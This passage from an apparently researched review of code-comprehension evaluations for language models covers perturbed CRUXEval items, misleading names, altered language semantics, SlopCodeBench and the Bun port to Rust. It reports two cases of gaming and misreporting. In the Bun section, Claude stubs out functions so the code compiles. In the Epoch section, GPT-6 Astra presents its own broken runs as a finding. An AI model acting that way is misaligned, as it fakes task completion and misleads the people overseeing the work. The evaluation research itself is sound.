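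GPT-5.2 named the right exception only 15% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5 Nano 72%. These scores probably understate the models' understanding, because the prompt, which came from the original benchmark, asked for the function's return value and never mentioned exceptions. When the researchers added a worked example and an instruction to give the exception if there was one, GPT-5.2's score rose to 81%, Gemini 3 Pro's to 98% and GPT-5 Nano's to 88%.

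So most of the failure came from how the researchers had asked the question. Spiess and colleagues describe the original behaviour as a kind of sycophancy, in which a model follows its instructions too literally. A student asked to fill in a returned value might also assume there was one. The scores with the new prompt are better evidence of what the models know, although GPT-5.2 still missed about a fifth of the exceptions.

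### Why GPT-5.2 did worse on anything new

The researchers also tried a longer prompt that told the models to consider exceptions and keep track of types. They tested it on inputs that don't cause exceptions, to check that it did no harm. It made almost no difference to Gemini or GPT-5 Nano, but GPT-5.2's score on the original questions fell from nearly perfect to 76%. The two middle rows of the table come from a slightly different set of programs, on which the models' original scores were nearly the same.

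| What the researchers changed | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Input | 79.6% | 96.6% | 99.4% |
| Structure of the code | 76.4% | 87.9% | 95.8% |
| Variable names | 75.8% | 93.9% | 98.4% |
| Prompt | 76.2% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| Prompt and input | 76.0% | 96.9% | 99.3% |

GPT-5.2 scored between 76% and 80% whatever the researchers changed. With the longer prompt, it did equally well on old and new inputs, so the new inputs can't have been much harder. The simplest explanation is that contamination inflated the 99% score. CRUXEval had been public for almost two years when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and the model may have learned the answers together with the exact wording of the questions. If so, a different prompt would make those answers harder to retrieve. The mention of exceptions also led GPT-5.2 to predict some that didn't happen,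 but only in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, far too few to account for a drop of 23 points.

The settings may explain why a leading model would get only 76% to 80% on simple functions when it can't rely on memory, which contamination doesn't explain. Spiess and colleagues used each model's default settings, because developers rarely change them, but the defaults may involve different amounts of reasoning for different models. Their original prompt also told the models to write only the answer. If GPT-5.2 did little hidden reasoning by default, it had to answer almost immediately, and GPT-4 got only 63% on CRUXEval under that condition. More reasoning by default could also explain why the smaller GPT-5 Nano did better. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed model and therefore less likely to overfit, but they didn't test this.

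The evidence for contamination is indirect, and an unnoticed difference between the first run and the later ones would produce the same pattern. Repeating the original questions with a trivially different prompt and with reasoning set to high would help separate the causes. Until then, GPT-5.2's results are good evidence that a 99% score on an old benchmark can be misleading, but only weak evidence about how well the model can trace code when it reasons at length.

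### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Four kinds of automatic rewrite produced the change in structure shown in the table. They mirrored comparisons, swapped the branches of `if` statements, turned `for` loops into `while` loops and inserted lines that have no effect. CoRE, in the previous section, compared programs that different models had written for the same problem. Automatic rewrites are a more controlled test because the tester knows exactly what changed.

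Most of the 11 open models lost less than five points from these rewrites. The two Nemotron models lost the most, about ten points. Using random variable names from popular Python projects usually lowered scores even less. Apart from GPT-5.2, the models were fairly stable, but GPT-5 Nano's nine-point loss shows that small changes in structure can lower the score even of a model that handles new inputs easily.

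Another experiment tested nine models with five rewrites. Spiess and colleagues used the same kinds of rewrite for four of these, including renaming variables, but did not use the fifth, loop unrolling. In the example function, mirroring a comparison would change `x > 0` to `0 < x`, and unrolling the loop would replace it with a copy of its body for each pass.

In an earlier round with six small open models, no single rewrite lowered a model's accuracy by more than about eight points. But each model got different programs right depending on the version. Qwen2.5-Coder gave the correct output for 62% of the original programs, while for 93% of the programs it was correct on at least one of the six versions. The researchers concluded that its predictions depend on syntax. Some of the variation may be randomness in the model's answers, which they could have measured by asking about each unchanged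 program six times.

In the later results, rewrites lowered accuracy by up to 70%, and some of the largest drops were among the strongest models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A 70% drop would take a nearly perfect model down to about 29%, roughly level with the weakest of the small open models. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with the three or four points that Gemini 3 Pro lost in the experiment by Spiess and colleagues.

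A scoring problem could produce a drop like this. Some loops can't easily be unrolled, for instance because the number of passes depends on the input. If the test counted every program without an unrolled version as a failure, the strong models would all get about the same low score, however well they understood the code. Unless the scoring avoids this problem, the 70% figure is poor evidence that strong models are fragile.

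In the same experiment, experts read the explanations that came with correct predictions. For the models trained on code, they judged that between 10% and 50% of the correct predictions were based on flawed reasoning. The share was about half for CodeGemma and 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder.

One function checks whether a string is made up of the first letters of a list of words. For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the answer is False, because the first letters spell "aa". The model Mistral answered False, but gave the false reason that the first letter of "apple" is not "a". Scoring only the output would have counted this as correct. The output could only be True or False, so a guess had an even chance of being right.

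These labels show that a correct answer often comes with an inaccurate explanation. It is less clear that the model guessed, because in most of the published examples it answered before explaining, so something other than the explanation may have produced the answer. The experts also judged the trace more than the description of the program. For example, they accepted one explanation in which the model got the purpose of the function wrong but correctly traced an input for which the loop never ran.

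### Misleading names

Names are the easiest part of a program to change without affecting its behaviour. They also give a reader useful information. Researchers can test what a model does when the names and the code disagree. For instance, *When Names Disappear* (2025) includes a test in which a function that adds up numbers is named `compute_max`.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) use the term "lexical superstition" for giving names too much weight. They replaced the names in 600 pieces of code with similar words, placeholders such as `var0`, or the names from an unrelated program. In their clearest test, the model had to choose which of two descriptions matched the code. One described that code, and the other described the program that had supplied the misleading names.

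| Names in the code | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Placeholders | 81.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| From the other program | 52.4% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did as well, or almost as well, with placeholders as with the original names, so they could match the code to its description without help from names. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time. They must have been following the misleading names, since removing the original ones had barely affected their results.

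The effect also appeared when models had to finish a partly written function, but it is harder to interpret there. In one case, the existing code started to calculate how far numbers lie from their average. After the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5 Turbo continued it by counting odd and even numbers. The model had no description of the task, and a programmer seeing that name above that code might also conclude that the code was wrong rather than the name.

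Two further results limit how far the finding applies. When models were asked what type of data a variable held and the nearby code made the answer clear, renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three points, and sometimes raised it. Names seem to matter less when the answer is easy to find without them. The summarising test, which scores a summary by its overlap with a reference, also proved a poor measure of understanding. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18.8 on the original code and 12.8 with misleading names, but still scored 15.0 with all the symbols in the code in random order. A model can evidently do fairly well on that test by picking out words.

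Shen and colleagues told the models that the names might be wrong and asked them to replace the names with neutral ones before answering. This helped, but none of the models recovered its original score. Training smaller models on code with placeholders also helped with misleading names, but made them slightly worse on ordinary code.

All the models in this study are old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but at least one result suggests the problem hasn't disappeared. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. This doesn't prove that it misread the code, because it may have detected the mismatch and left the names alone. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro lost only about one point when Spiess and colleagues gave variables irrelevant names. Names are probably less misleading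 when a model traces an output step by step than when it describes what a program is for.

### Small edits that change the result

A model that ignores names and layout could still be recognising a familiar program and reciting what it normally does. Changing what the program does tests for this. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, made one small edit to each program, such as `+` to `-`, `<` to `<=`, `and` to `or`, or 1 to 0. They kept an edit only if the program still ran and gave a different output for the chosen input. If several edits qualified, they chose the edited program whose executed lines most closely matched the original's, so that it would be about as hard to trace.

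They also counted what they call reversion, where a model is given the edited program but answers with the original program's output. For the example function with `>=`, an answer of 3 would be a reversion, and 4 would just be a mistake. Reversion is more informative than a drop in accuracy because it shows where the wrong answer probably came from.

The researchers used two main sets of list-processing programs. GPT-4o wrote the first, which contains common functions such as sorting and searching. A random generator built the second from basic list operations, and its programs do not resemble anything a person would write.

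| Model | Common functions: original | Edited | Reversion | Random programs: original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (2023) | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder appears to trace common functions well, but when they were edited, it gave the original output more than half the time. The random programs confirm that the edits didn't simply make the code harder. The model did equally badly on them before and after the edit, because it had no familiar program to rely on. GPT-4o had a milder version of the same weakness, and the two reasoning models had almost none of it.

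Some students in the 2004 study also made this mistake. They overlooked where a loop stopped and answered for the program they expected to see. But DeepSeek-Coder did it on more than half of the edited programs, after getting nearly all of the originals right.

A common way to rule out memorised answers is to use problems published after the model's training data ends. Yang and colleagues tested models on contest solutions from before and after that date. DeepSeek-Coder 33B scored 47% on the old problems and 35% on the new ones, so it may have remembered some of the old ones, though the new ones could also have been harder. GPT-4o scored 91% on the old problems and 89% on the new ones. But when the researchers edited the new problems, GPT-4o dropped to 80%, and 9% of its answers were the output of the original program rather than the edited one.

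GPT-4o can't have memorised solutions written after its training ended. But Yang and colleagues suggest that new code still contains old patterns, which a model can rely on without having seen the program itself. Using recent problems therefore protects against memorised answers, but not against guesses based on what similar code usually does.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed each model both versions of a program and asked it to trace whichever one it was more confident about, without mentioning that one was an edited copy. On common functions, o3-mini chose the original 97% of the time, although it could trace both versions almost perfectly. On the random programs, it chose each version about half the time. So o3-mini could tell the ordinary version of a function from the altered one, but recognising a familiar program is a problem only when the model doesn't go on to read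 the rest of the code.

In January 2025, o3-mini made almost no mistakes when predicting the output of short edited programs, so this task no longer distinguishes strong reasoning models. Describing the edited code may be harder. In the experiment by Khatib and colleagues, GPT-5.2's explanations missed 15% of small edits, perhaps because summarizing code gives the model less reason to check every symbol than tracing it does.

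### Changing the rules of the language

Testers can also leave the program as it is and change what its symbols mean. An early version of this test, by Zhaofeng Wu and others in 2023, used a variant of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. A model that works through the rules should be able to adapt, while one that relies on familiar patterns will give the answer for ordinary Python.

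*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a large benchmark. The researchers gave the model programs in a small C-like language, each with a complete set of formal rules for the language. An ordinary rule might be that when both sides of a `+` are numbers, the result is their sum. The researchers altered the rules in two ways. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracts, `-` adds and `>` means "less than". The other replaced the symbols with characters from Caucasian Albanian, a script that hardly appears in modern text.

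If the example function followed the swapped rules, it would return -1 for the eight-number list. The test `x > 0` would pick out negative numbers, `cur + 1` would count downwards, and `best` would keep the lowest count. The function would therefore return the length of the longest run of negative numbers, with a minus sign in front. The only negative number in the list is -2, so that length is 1. A model that answered 3 would not have applied the new rules.

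Under ordinary rules, the best of the 11 models predicted the final values of a program's variables with up to 90% accuracy. Altered rules and more complex programs lowered this by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points. When models had to write out every step of a run, only a few got any whole trace right, and the best reached 35%. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what symbols usually mean instead of applying the rules they are given. The altered physics problems in the section on exams had a similar result.

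Habit is a natural explanation for mistakes with swapped symbols, and people would probably make them too. It doesn't explain mistakes with the Caucasian Albanian characters, because these had no previous meaning for the model to fall back on. But each of these rare characters took up several tokens, the small chunks in which models read text, so typical programs became about 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. The extra length may have caused some of the lost accuracy.

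Some of the same researchers tried to remove these complications in a follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026). They chose new symbols that each take up a single token. They also gave the model the easier task of saying whether a program would run successfully and, if not, which rule it would break. To create the failures, the researchers planted one of five errors in a working program, such as a division by zero or the use of an undeclared variable.

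The answer to this question still depends on the rules. When `*` and `/` trade meanings, `5 / 0` is a harmless multiplication, while `5 * 0` divides by zero and stops the program. The open models that Marinov and colleagues tested did especially poorly under altered rules, and their accuracy also fell as programs became longer and more complex. So the earlier failures can't be entirely due to having to write a long trace, although the model may still have to follow a long run to reach its short answer.

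A model may fail these tests and still understand ordinary code, just as a programmer who knows Python well may stumble over a version in which plus means minus. The tests reveal more about how a model gets its answers, since a model that applied the rules one by one would lose little accuracy when they changed. They also have some practical relevance, because many languages let programmers redefine what `+` does for their own data types, and a model that assumes the usual meaning will misread such code.

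## Modifying and extending a program

In the tests so far, the tester changed the program and the model predicted the result. In a harder test, the model makes the change itself. A model can give a complete description of the example function, "finds the longest run of positive numbers", without mentioning `cur`. To change the function, it has to find the lines responsible for the behaviour, work out what else depends on them and preserve everything else the function does. As with tracing, the tester can grade the result by running code.

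### A test in four steps

Suppose that users of the example function also want to know where the longest run starts. In the list 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7, the run 4, 5, 6 starts at position 3, counting from 0 as Python does. If two runs tie, the function should report the first one. If the list has no positive number, the position should be `None`, Python's value for "nothing". A tester could use this request to compare explaining with modifying:

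1. **Explain.** The model describes what the function does and what `cur` and `best` are for.
2. **Predict.** The tester shows the model a proposed edit and asks what the function would then return. The edit might store the current position whenever `best` changes. For the eight-number list this would give 5, because `best` last changes at the end of the longest run.
3. **Edit.** The model makes the change.
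4. **Run hidden tests.** Some check the new behaviour (the position) and others the old behaviour (the length).

A correct edit adds a variable and a little arithmetic:

```python
def f(numbers):
    best = 0
    cur = 0
    start = None
    for i, x in enumerate(numbers):
        if x > 0:
            cur = cur + 1
            if cur > best:
                best = cur
                start = i - cur + 1
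        else:
            cur = 0
    return best, start
```

Here `i` is the position of the current number, so the run in progress started at `i - cur + 1`. The table compares this edit with four plausible wrong ones. Each cell gives the length and then the position, with mistakes in bold:

| Edit | 3, 1, -2, 4, 5, 6, 0, 7 | 1, 2, -1, 3, 4 | -1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 3 | 2, 0 | 0, None |
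| Stores `i` when `best` changes | 3, **5** | 2, **1** | 0, None |
| Stores the start of every new run | 3, **7** | 2, **3** | 0, None |
| Uses `>=` when comparing `cur` with `best` | 3, 3 | 2, **3** | 0, None |
| Returns `best` twice | 3, 3 | 2, **2** | 0, **0** |

The eight-number list is a poor test by itself. Its longest run has length 3 and starts at position 3, so even a program that returns `best` twice passes. The second list contains a tie and catches all four mistakes.

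The change can also break code outside the function, which used to return one number and now returns two. If another part of the program contains `if f(scores) > 2`, that line will crash, because Python can't compare a pair with a number. An accurate explanation of the function wouldn't reveal this problem. The model has to look for the places that use the function, and the hidden tests should run them too.

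With enough programs, the tester can check whether the explanations say anything about the ability to edit:

P(edit passes | explanation accurate) − P(edit passes | explanation inaccurate)

If a model is about as successful at editing programs it explained badly as programs it explained well, a good explanation is no reason to trust it with a change. A higher success rate on the well-explained programs is harder to interpret, because easy programs are easier both to explain and to edit. The tester should therefore compare programs of similar difficulty.

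### Diagnosing a bug and fixing it

Few studies score explanation and modification on the same code. The potemkin study compared models' definitions of concepts with their edits, but it used no code. *RepoDebug* (2025) comes closest. It tests whether models can identify the type of an error in a software project, locate it and correct it. Models sometimes fixed a bug even when they gave the wrong error type or line number.

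This is the reverse of a potemkin, since the model could do more than its explanation suggested. Part of the mismatch may be trivial, because a model that counts lines badly can give the wrong number for a line it has correctly identified, and two people might reasonably put the same bug in different categories. A fairer test would ask the model to quote the faulty line and give an input that triggers the bug.

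*RepoDebug* also found that models often edited code unrelated to the error. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) tests more directly whether a model that "fixes" a program has repaired it or written a new one. With a simple prompt, models changed unnecessary lines even when the bug was confined to a small part of the code. Their fixes for such bugs scored 0.83 for similarity to the original. Automatically tuning the prompt to reward small, working fixes raised the similarity to 0.93, but the models then solved fewer problems. The study concludes that models are better at writing a solution from scratch than at repairing one with minimal changes.

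A model that recognises the task can throw away the faulty program and write a standard solution, which shows that it can solve the task but not that it understands the program. To repair the program, it has to work out what the existing lines do and which one is wrong. The success rate may be lower with small fixes because some of the earlier successes were rewrites, or because the prompt gave the models two demands to satisfy instead of one.

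Testers can make rewriting less useful by choosing programs with deliberate quirks that the new version must keep. If the example function were meant to count zeros as positive, a model that rewrote it from its apparent purpose would probably lose that behaviour, and a hidden test with a zero in the list would reveal the error. Large projects also discourage rewriting because they have too much code to replace.

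### Answering questions about a large project

Before changing a large project, a programmer has to understand how its parts work together. *SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tests this understanding with 9,072 multiple-choice questions about 12 Python projects. Each question requires the model to connect two or three pieces of code, often from different files. One question, for example, is how a size of 0 set in one file affects the layout of a plot drawn in another.

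The best of 15 models, Llama 3.3 70B, got 74% right, compared with 25% for guessing. But Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 72%, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, scored 61%. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that DeepSeek-R1's design, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs, makes it harder for the model to connect information.

Errors in the answer key may be a simpler explanation. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options. When it later took the test, its answers matched the key, most of which it had written, only about 66% of the time. The researchers corrected 66 answers, but only where at least 11 of 12 models agreed on a different one. Many errors could have survived that check, and a strong model would lose marks whenever it answered correctly and the key was wrong.

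In the main test, the model also receives exactly the pieces of code it needs, whereas someone making a change has to find them first. When the researchers used a search tool to find them, its top ten results included only 45% of them on average. So even a perfect score on the main test wouldn't show that a model can find the relevant code, which is one of the hardest parts of modifying a project.

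A combined test would be fairly easy to build because the 12 projects come from SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark. For each bug, the tester could ask a model questions about the code involved, have the same model fix the bug, and see whether correct answers predict successful fixes. Until someone does this, we can't tell from scores on the two kinds of test whether models understand the code they fix.

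### Extending a program again and again

A single edit may work even if the model understands only a small part of the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a longer test in which coding agents have to keep extending programs they wrote themselves. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages called checkpoints.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code:

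1. The first version searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. The second also handles JavaScript and C++.
3. The third matches code by its structure.
4. The fourth adds rules for selecting matches and fixing code automatically.
5. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

At each checkpoint, the agent sees only the new requirements and its existing code, not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out how its own program works by reading it. The requirements describe what the program must do, but not how to organise it. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second and fifth versions.

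The agent never sees the tests or their results. Some check core features that the requirements mention or show in an example. Others check error handling and less obvious cases, and regression tests repeat every test from earlier checkpoints. The table shows six of the 15 models. The first three columns give the share of all checkpoints passed, and the last two are measures of untidiness, explained below:

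| Model | All tests | All except regression tests | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

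No agent completed any of the 36 problems. Agents passed the core tests at 65% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 36% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar result from EvoClaw, Deng and others' benchmark of 98 linked milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

The 14.8% figure makes the agents look worse than they are. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests at two-thirds of the checkpoints, and many of the other tests cover cases the requirements don't specify. An agent may fail one of these because it guessed wrong about what the user wanted, even if it understands its own code.

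The gap between the first two columns seems more relevant to modification. At 26 of the 196 checkpoints, GPT-5.5 passed every test of the new features but failed at least one older test. But the agent didn't necessarily break anything, because it may have already failed the same older tests at earlier checkpoints. A better measure would count only tests that the program passed at one checkpoint and failed at the next.

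The drop in core scores is also hard to interpret, because the later requirements may be harder. Orlanski and colleagues had each agent build on its own code from start to finish, so that its early decisions would affect its later work. A useful comparison would give the same late requirements to an agent that starts from clean code. If that agent did much better than the ones working from their own code, the drop would be due to the untidy code.

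### Measuring untidy code

The two untidiness scores are attempts to capture problems that passing tests can hide. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. For each function f, the researchers calculate a "mass":

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

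Erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

The original example function has one loop and two `if` statements, so its complexity is 4. It has 11 lines, so its mass is 4 × √11, or about 13. Suppose a program contains three functions like this one and a fourth with 64 lines and a complexity of 15. The fourth function has a mass of 15 × √64 = 120 out of a total of about 160, so the program's erosion is 0.75, the same as Claude Opus 4.6's average.

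Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or that one of 137 automatic rules flags as wasteful, such as lines that build a list by hand where a built-in function would do.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding code to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240. The model wrote a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options, although one shared function could have handled them all.

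For comparison, the researchers measured 473 open-source Python projects written by humans. Average erosion was 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion rose over time in only 53% of the human projects.

Agents seem to write untidier code than people, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers based some of the 137 rules on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the rules may miss habits that are more common in people. It is also hard to compare how quickly the code got worse. Erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint for agents and by 0.005 per step in a typical human project, but every checkpoint adds features, while the human steps were between randomly sampled changes, some of which may have been tiny.

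### Whether untidy code shows poor comprehension

An agent can write untidy code and still understand it. It may be bad at design, which requires guessing what users will want next, or it may have no reason to be tidy. The standard prompt asked the agents only to solve the problem and keep track of the software they relied on. Putting everything in one function is a reasonable shortcut if an agent expects no further requests.

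The researchers told three models which kinds of verbose and overcomplicated code to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. So the model could write much tidier code when asked, and much of the original untidiness must have come from habit or incentives. The instructions mostly didn't stop the code from getting worse over time, although GPT-5.4's code became tidier from start to finish.

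Tidier code didn't help the agents make later changes either. The share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, GPT-5.4's fell from 10.7% to 9.2%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's stayed at 11.2%. If the agents had been failing because they couldn't follow their own tangled code, these scores should have risen. The extra instructions may have distracted them from the task, which could have hidden a small benefit. But with the standard prompt, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 also passed every test equally often, even though their code differed greatly in tidiness.

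I would therefore give the erosion and verbosity scores little weight as evidence of comprehension. They matter more to people who have to read the code later. The hidden tests are better evidence, and on those the agents could usually add the main features but seldom got every detail right.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A much more impressive result comes from Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others looking for faults in it, while Sumner monitored them and adjusted their instructions. The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner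 estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this isn't a neutral account. But the result is a working program that outsiders can test.

A port is easier than most large changes in one respect, because the old code already defines what the new code should do. Sumner also asked for a close translation that kept the original structure. Like a student who explains code line by line, a model could translate much of the code without knowing what the whole program was for.

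Some of the work required more than that. Rust checks how long each piece of memory stays in use, but Zig code doesn't record this in a form that Rust can check, so Claude had to work it out by following each data field through the program. The reviewing copies of Claude also found faults that the compiler had missed. In one case, the new code handed some memory to another component to close, then freed it before that component had finished. The reviewer, which saw only the changed code, correctly predicted that the program would use the memory after freeing it. Sumner gives only a few examples, so we don't know how many false alarms the reviewers raised.

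The mistakes that got through are also informative. Bun's account of the port lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one, in simplified form:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == index)            // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index)    // Rust
```

A line of Zig and its Rust counterpart both add a file to a list and check the result. The Zig line always adds the file, but the released version of a Rust program leaves out the whole line, so the file is never added. This broke a feature that updates a web page as its developer edits the code, but only in the released version. Treating the two lines as equivalent resembles the mistakes models make when a tester changes the meaning of familiar symbols, and experienced programmers do it too.

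### What Bun's tests contributed

Bun's developers wrote its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests contained almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that the Rust version passed them all before the merge, with none skipped or deleted.

The programmer Willison (2026) calls this test suite "a crucial enabling factor". Claude used it to find what still didn't work and treated each failure as a task. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. The Ladybird web browser project also used AI to move part of its code to Rust. According to Willison, it too began with fairly self-contained parts that had extensive tests.

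Feedback from the tests alone doesn't explain the translation's success, because Claude translated the whole program before any of it ran. In the first full test run, after some repairs, roughly three-quarters of the test files passed, assuming the run covered the whole suite. Far fewer would have passed if Claude had made random changes to the half a million lines of code.

Users have since tried the port on code outside the test suite. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on it since June 2026, and Sumner writes that few people noticed the change. Nineteen known regressions is a small number for a program this size, though there are probably more.

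Bun is strong evidence that a recent model can preserve the behaviour of a very large program when it has the original code, thorough tests and a supervising engineer. This doesn't contradict the low scores on SlopCodeBench, where the agents used older models, had no tests to work with, and had to decide for themselves how new features should behave. Bun can't show how well Claude would have done without the tests.

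### Trial and error

Like the students who fiddle with a program until it works, an agent can keep changing code until it passes the visible tests, and it can do so much faster. If each attempt has a chance p of passing the visible tests by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts will pass 14% of the time, and at least one of 50 will pass 92% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent can learn from each failure, and this usually makes passing more likely.

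An agent can also pass the visible check without doing the work. When Sumner asked Claude to make every part of Bun compile, it replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled but didn't do anything useful. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

Hidden tests make both strategies less effective. If the only visible test of the new example function is the eight-number list, an agent could return `best` twice and pass. A hidden test with the list 1, 2, -1, 3, 4 would catch this. The result of each submission reveals something about the hidden tests, so a tester should limit the number of submissions and report how many the agent used. In SlopCodeBench, an agent gets no results before moving on. It can still run its program and write its own tests, but writing tests requires knowing the right answers.

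An agent that works by trial and error may still understand the program, since good programmers also run their code and use failures to work out what they misunderstood. To distinguish this from guessing, a tester could ask the agent to predict the result of each edit before running it. An agent that understands the program should predict more accurately as it learns from its failures, while one that is guessing should improve little.

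### Work without automatic tests

Some work has no test suite, because a person has to judge whether the result is good enough. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, using the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

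*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides only indirect evidence about code, because many of its tasks involve other skills, such as designing graphics or drafting articles. In an earlier round, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the averages leave out at least one thing that models do well.

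One failure from the earlier round does bear on comprehension. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra received no warning that the setup was wrong, so to notice the mistake, it would have had to work out how its own setting affected the results.

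## Questions about code the model wrote itself

GPT-6 Astra misread the results of an experiment it had set up itself. Testers can look for this kind of failure more systematically with code by having a model write a program and then asking it questions about that program, as teachers do with students. A wrong answer looks especially bad because the model chose every line, but a model's connection to its earlier work is weaker than a student's, which affects what the answers mean.

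### How a tool generates the questions

Software generates these questions for models as it does for students, by analysing the program, running it and filling in templates. Analysing and running the program also provides the correct answers, so nobody has to mark the responses by hand.

QLCpy, an open-source tool for Python, has eight templates. Seven of them fit the example function, if the `def` line is line 1 and the input is the eight-number list:

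| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter names | Which names are parameters of the function? | `numbers` |
| Variable names | Which of `best`, `for` and `return` are variables? | `best` |
| Loop end | A loop starts on line 4. Which is the last line inside it? | 10 |
| Variable declaration | Line 11 uses `best`. Which line creates it? | 2 |
| Variable role | What is the role of `best`? | It holds a value until a more suitable one replaces it |
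| Loop count | How many times does the loop on line 4 execute? | 8 |
| Variable trace | Which values does the program assign to `best`, in order? | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The eighth template asks for the purpose of a particular line, such as guarding against division by zero. The example has no such line, so the tool would leave the question out.

The variable trace question is the hardest to answer from the function's purpose alone. Someone who knows only that the function returns 3 can't tell what value `best` had at each step, and someone who confuses `best` with `cur` would answer 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1.

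Each programming language needs its own question generator. Existing generators couldn't handle Scratch, so *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) describes new questions and a new analysis for it.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GPT-3.5's programs

The main experiment of this kind on language models dates from 2024, and both models it tested are now very old. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas had GPT-3.5 solve six introductory Python exercises, such as finding the longest word in a string or averaging the positive numbers in a list. For each exercise, they kept ten different solutions that passed its tests and used no features too advanced for the course or for QLCpy, which then generated 399 multiple-choice questions from the 60 programs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered all the questions and explained their answers.

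| Type of question | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter names | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Variable names | 60 | 73% | 98% |
| Loop end | 50 | 40% | 72% |
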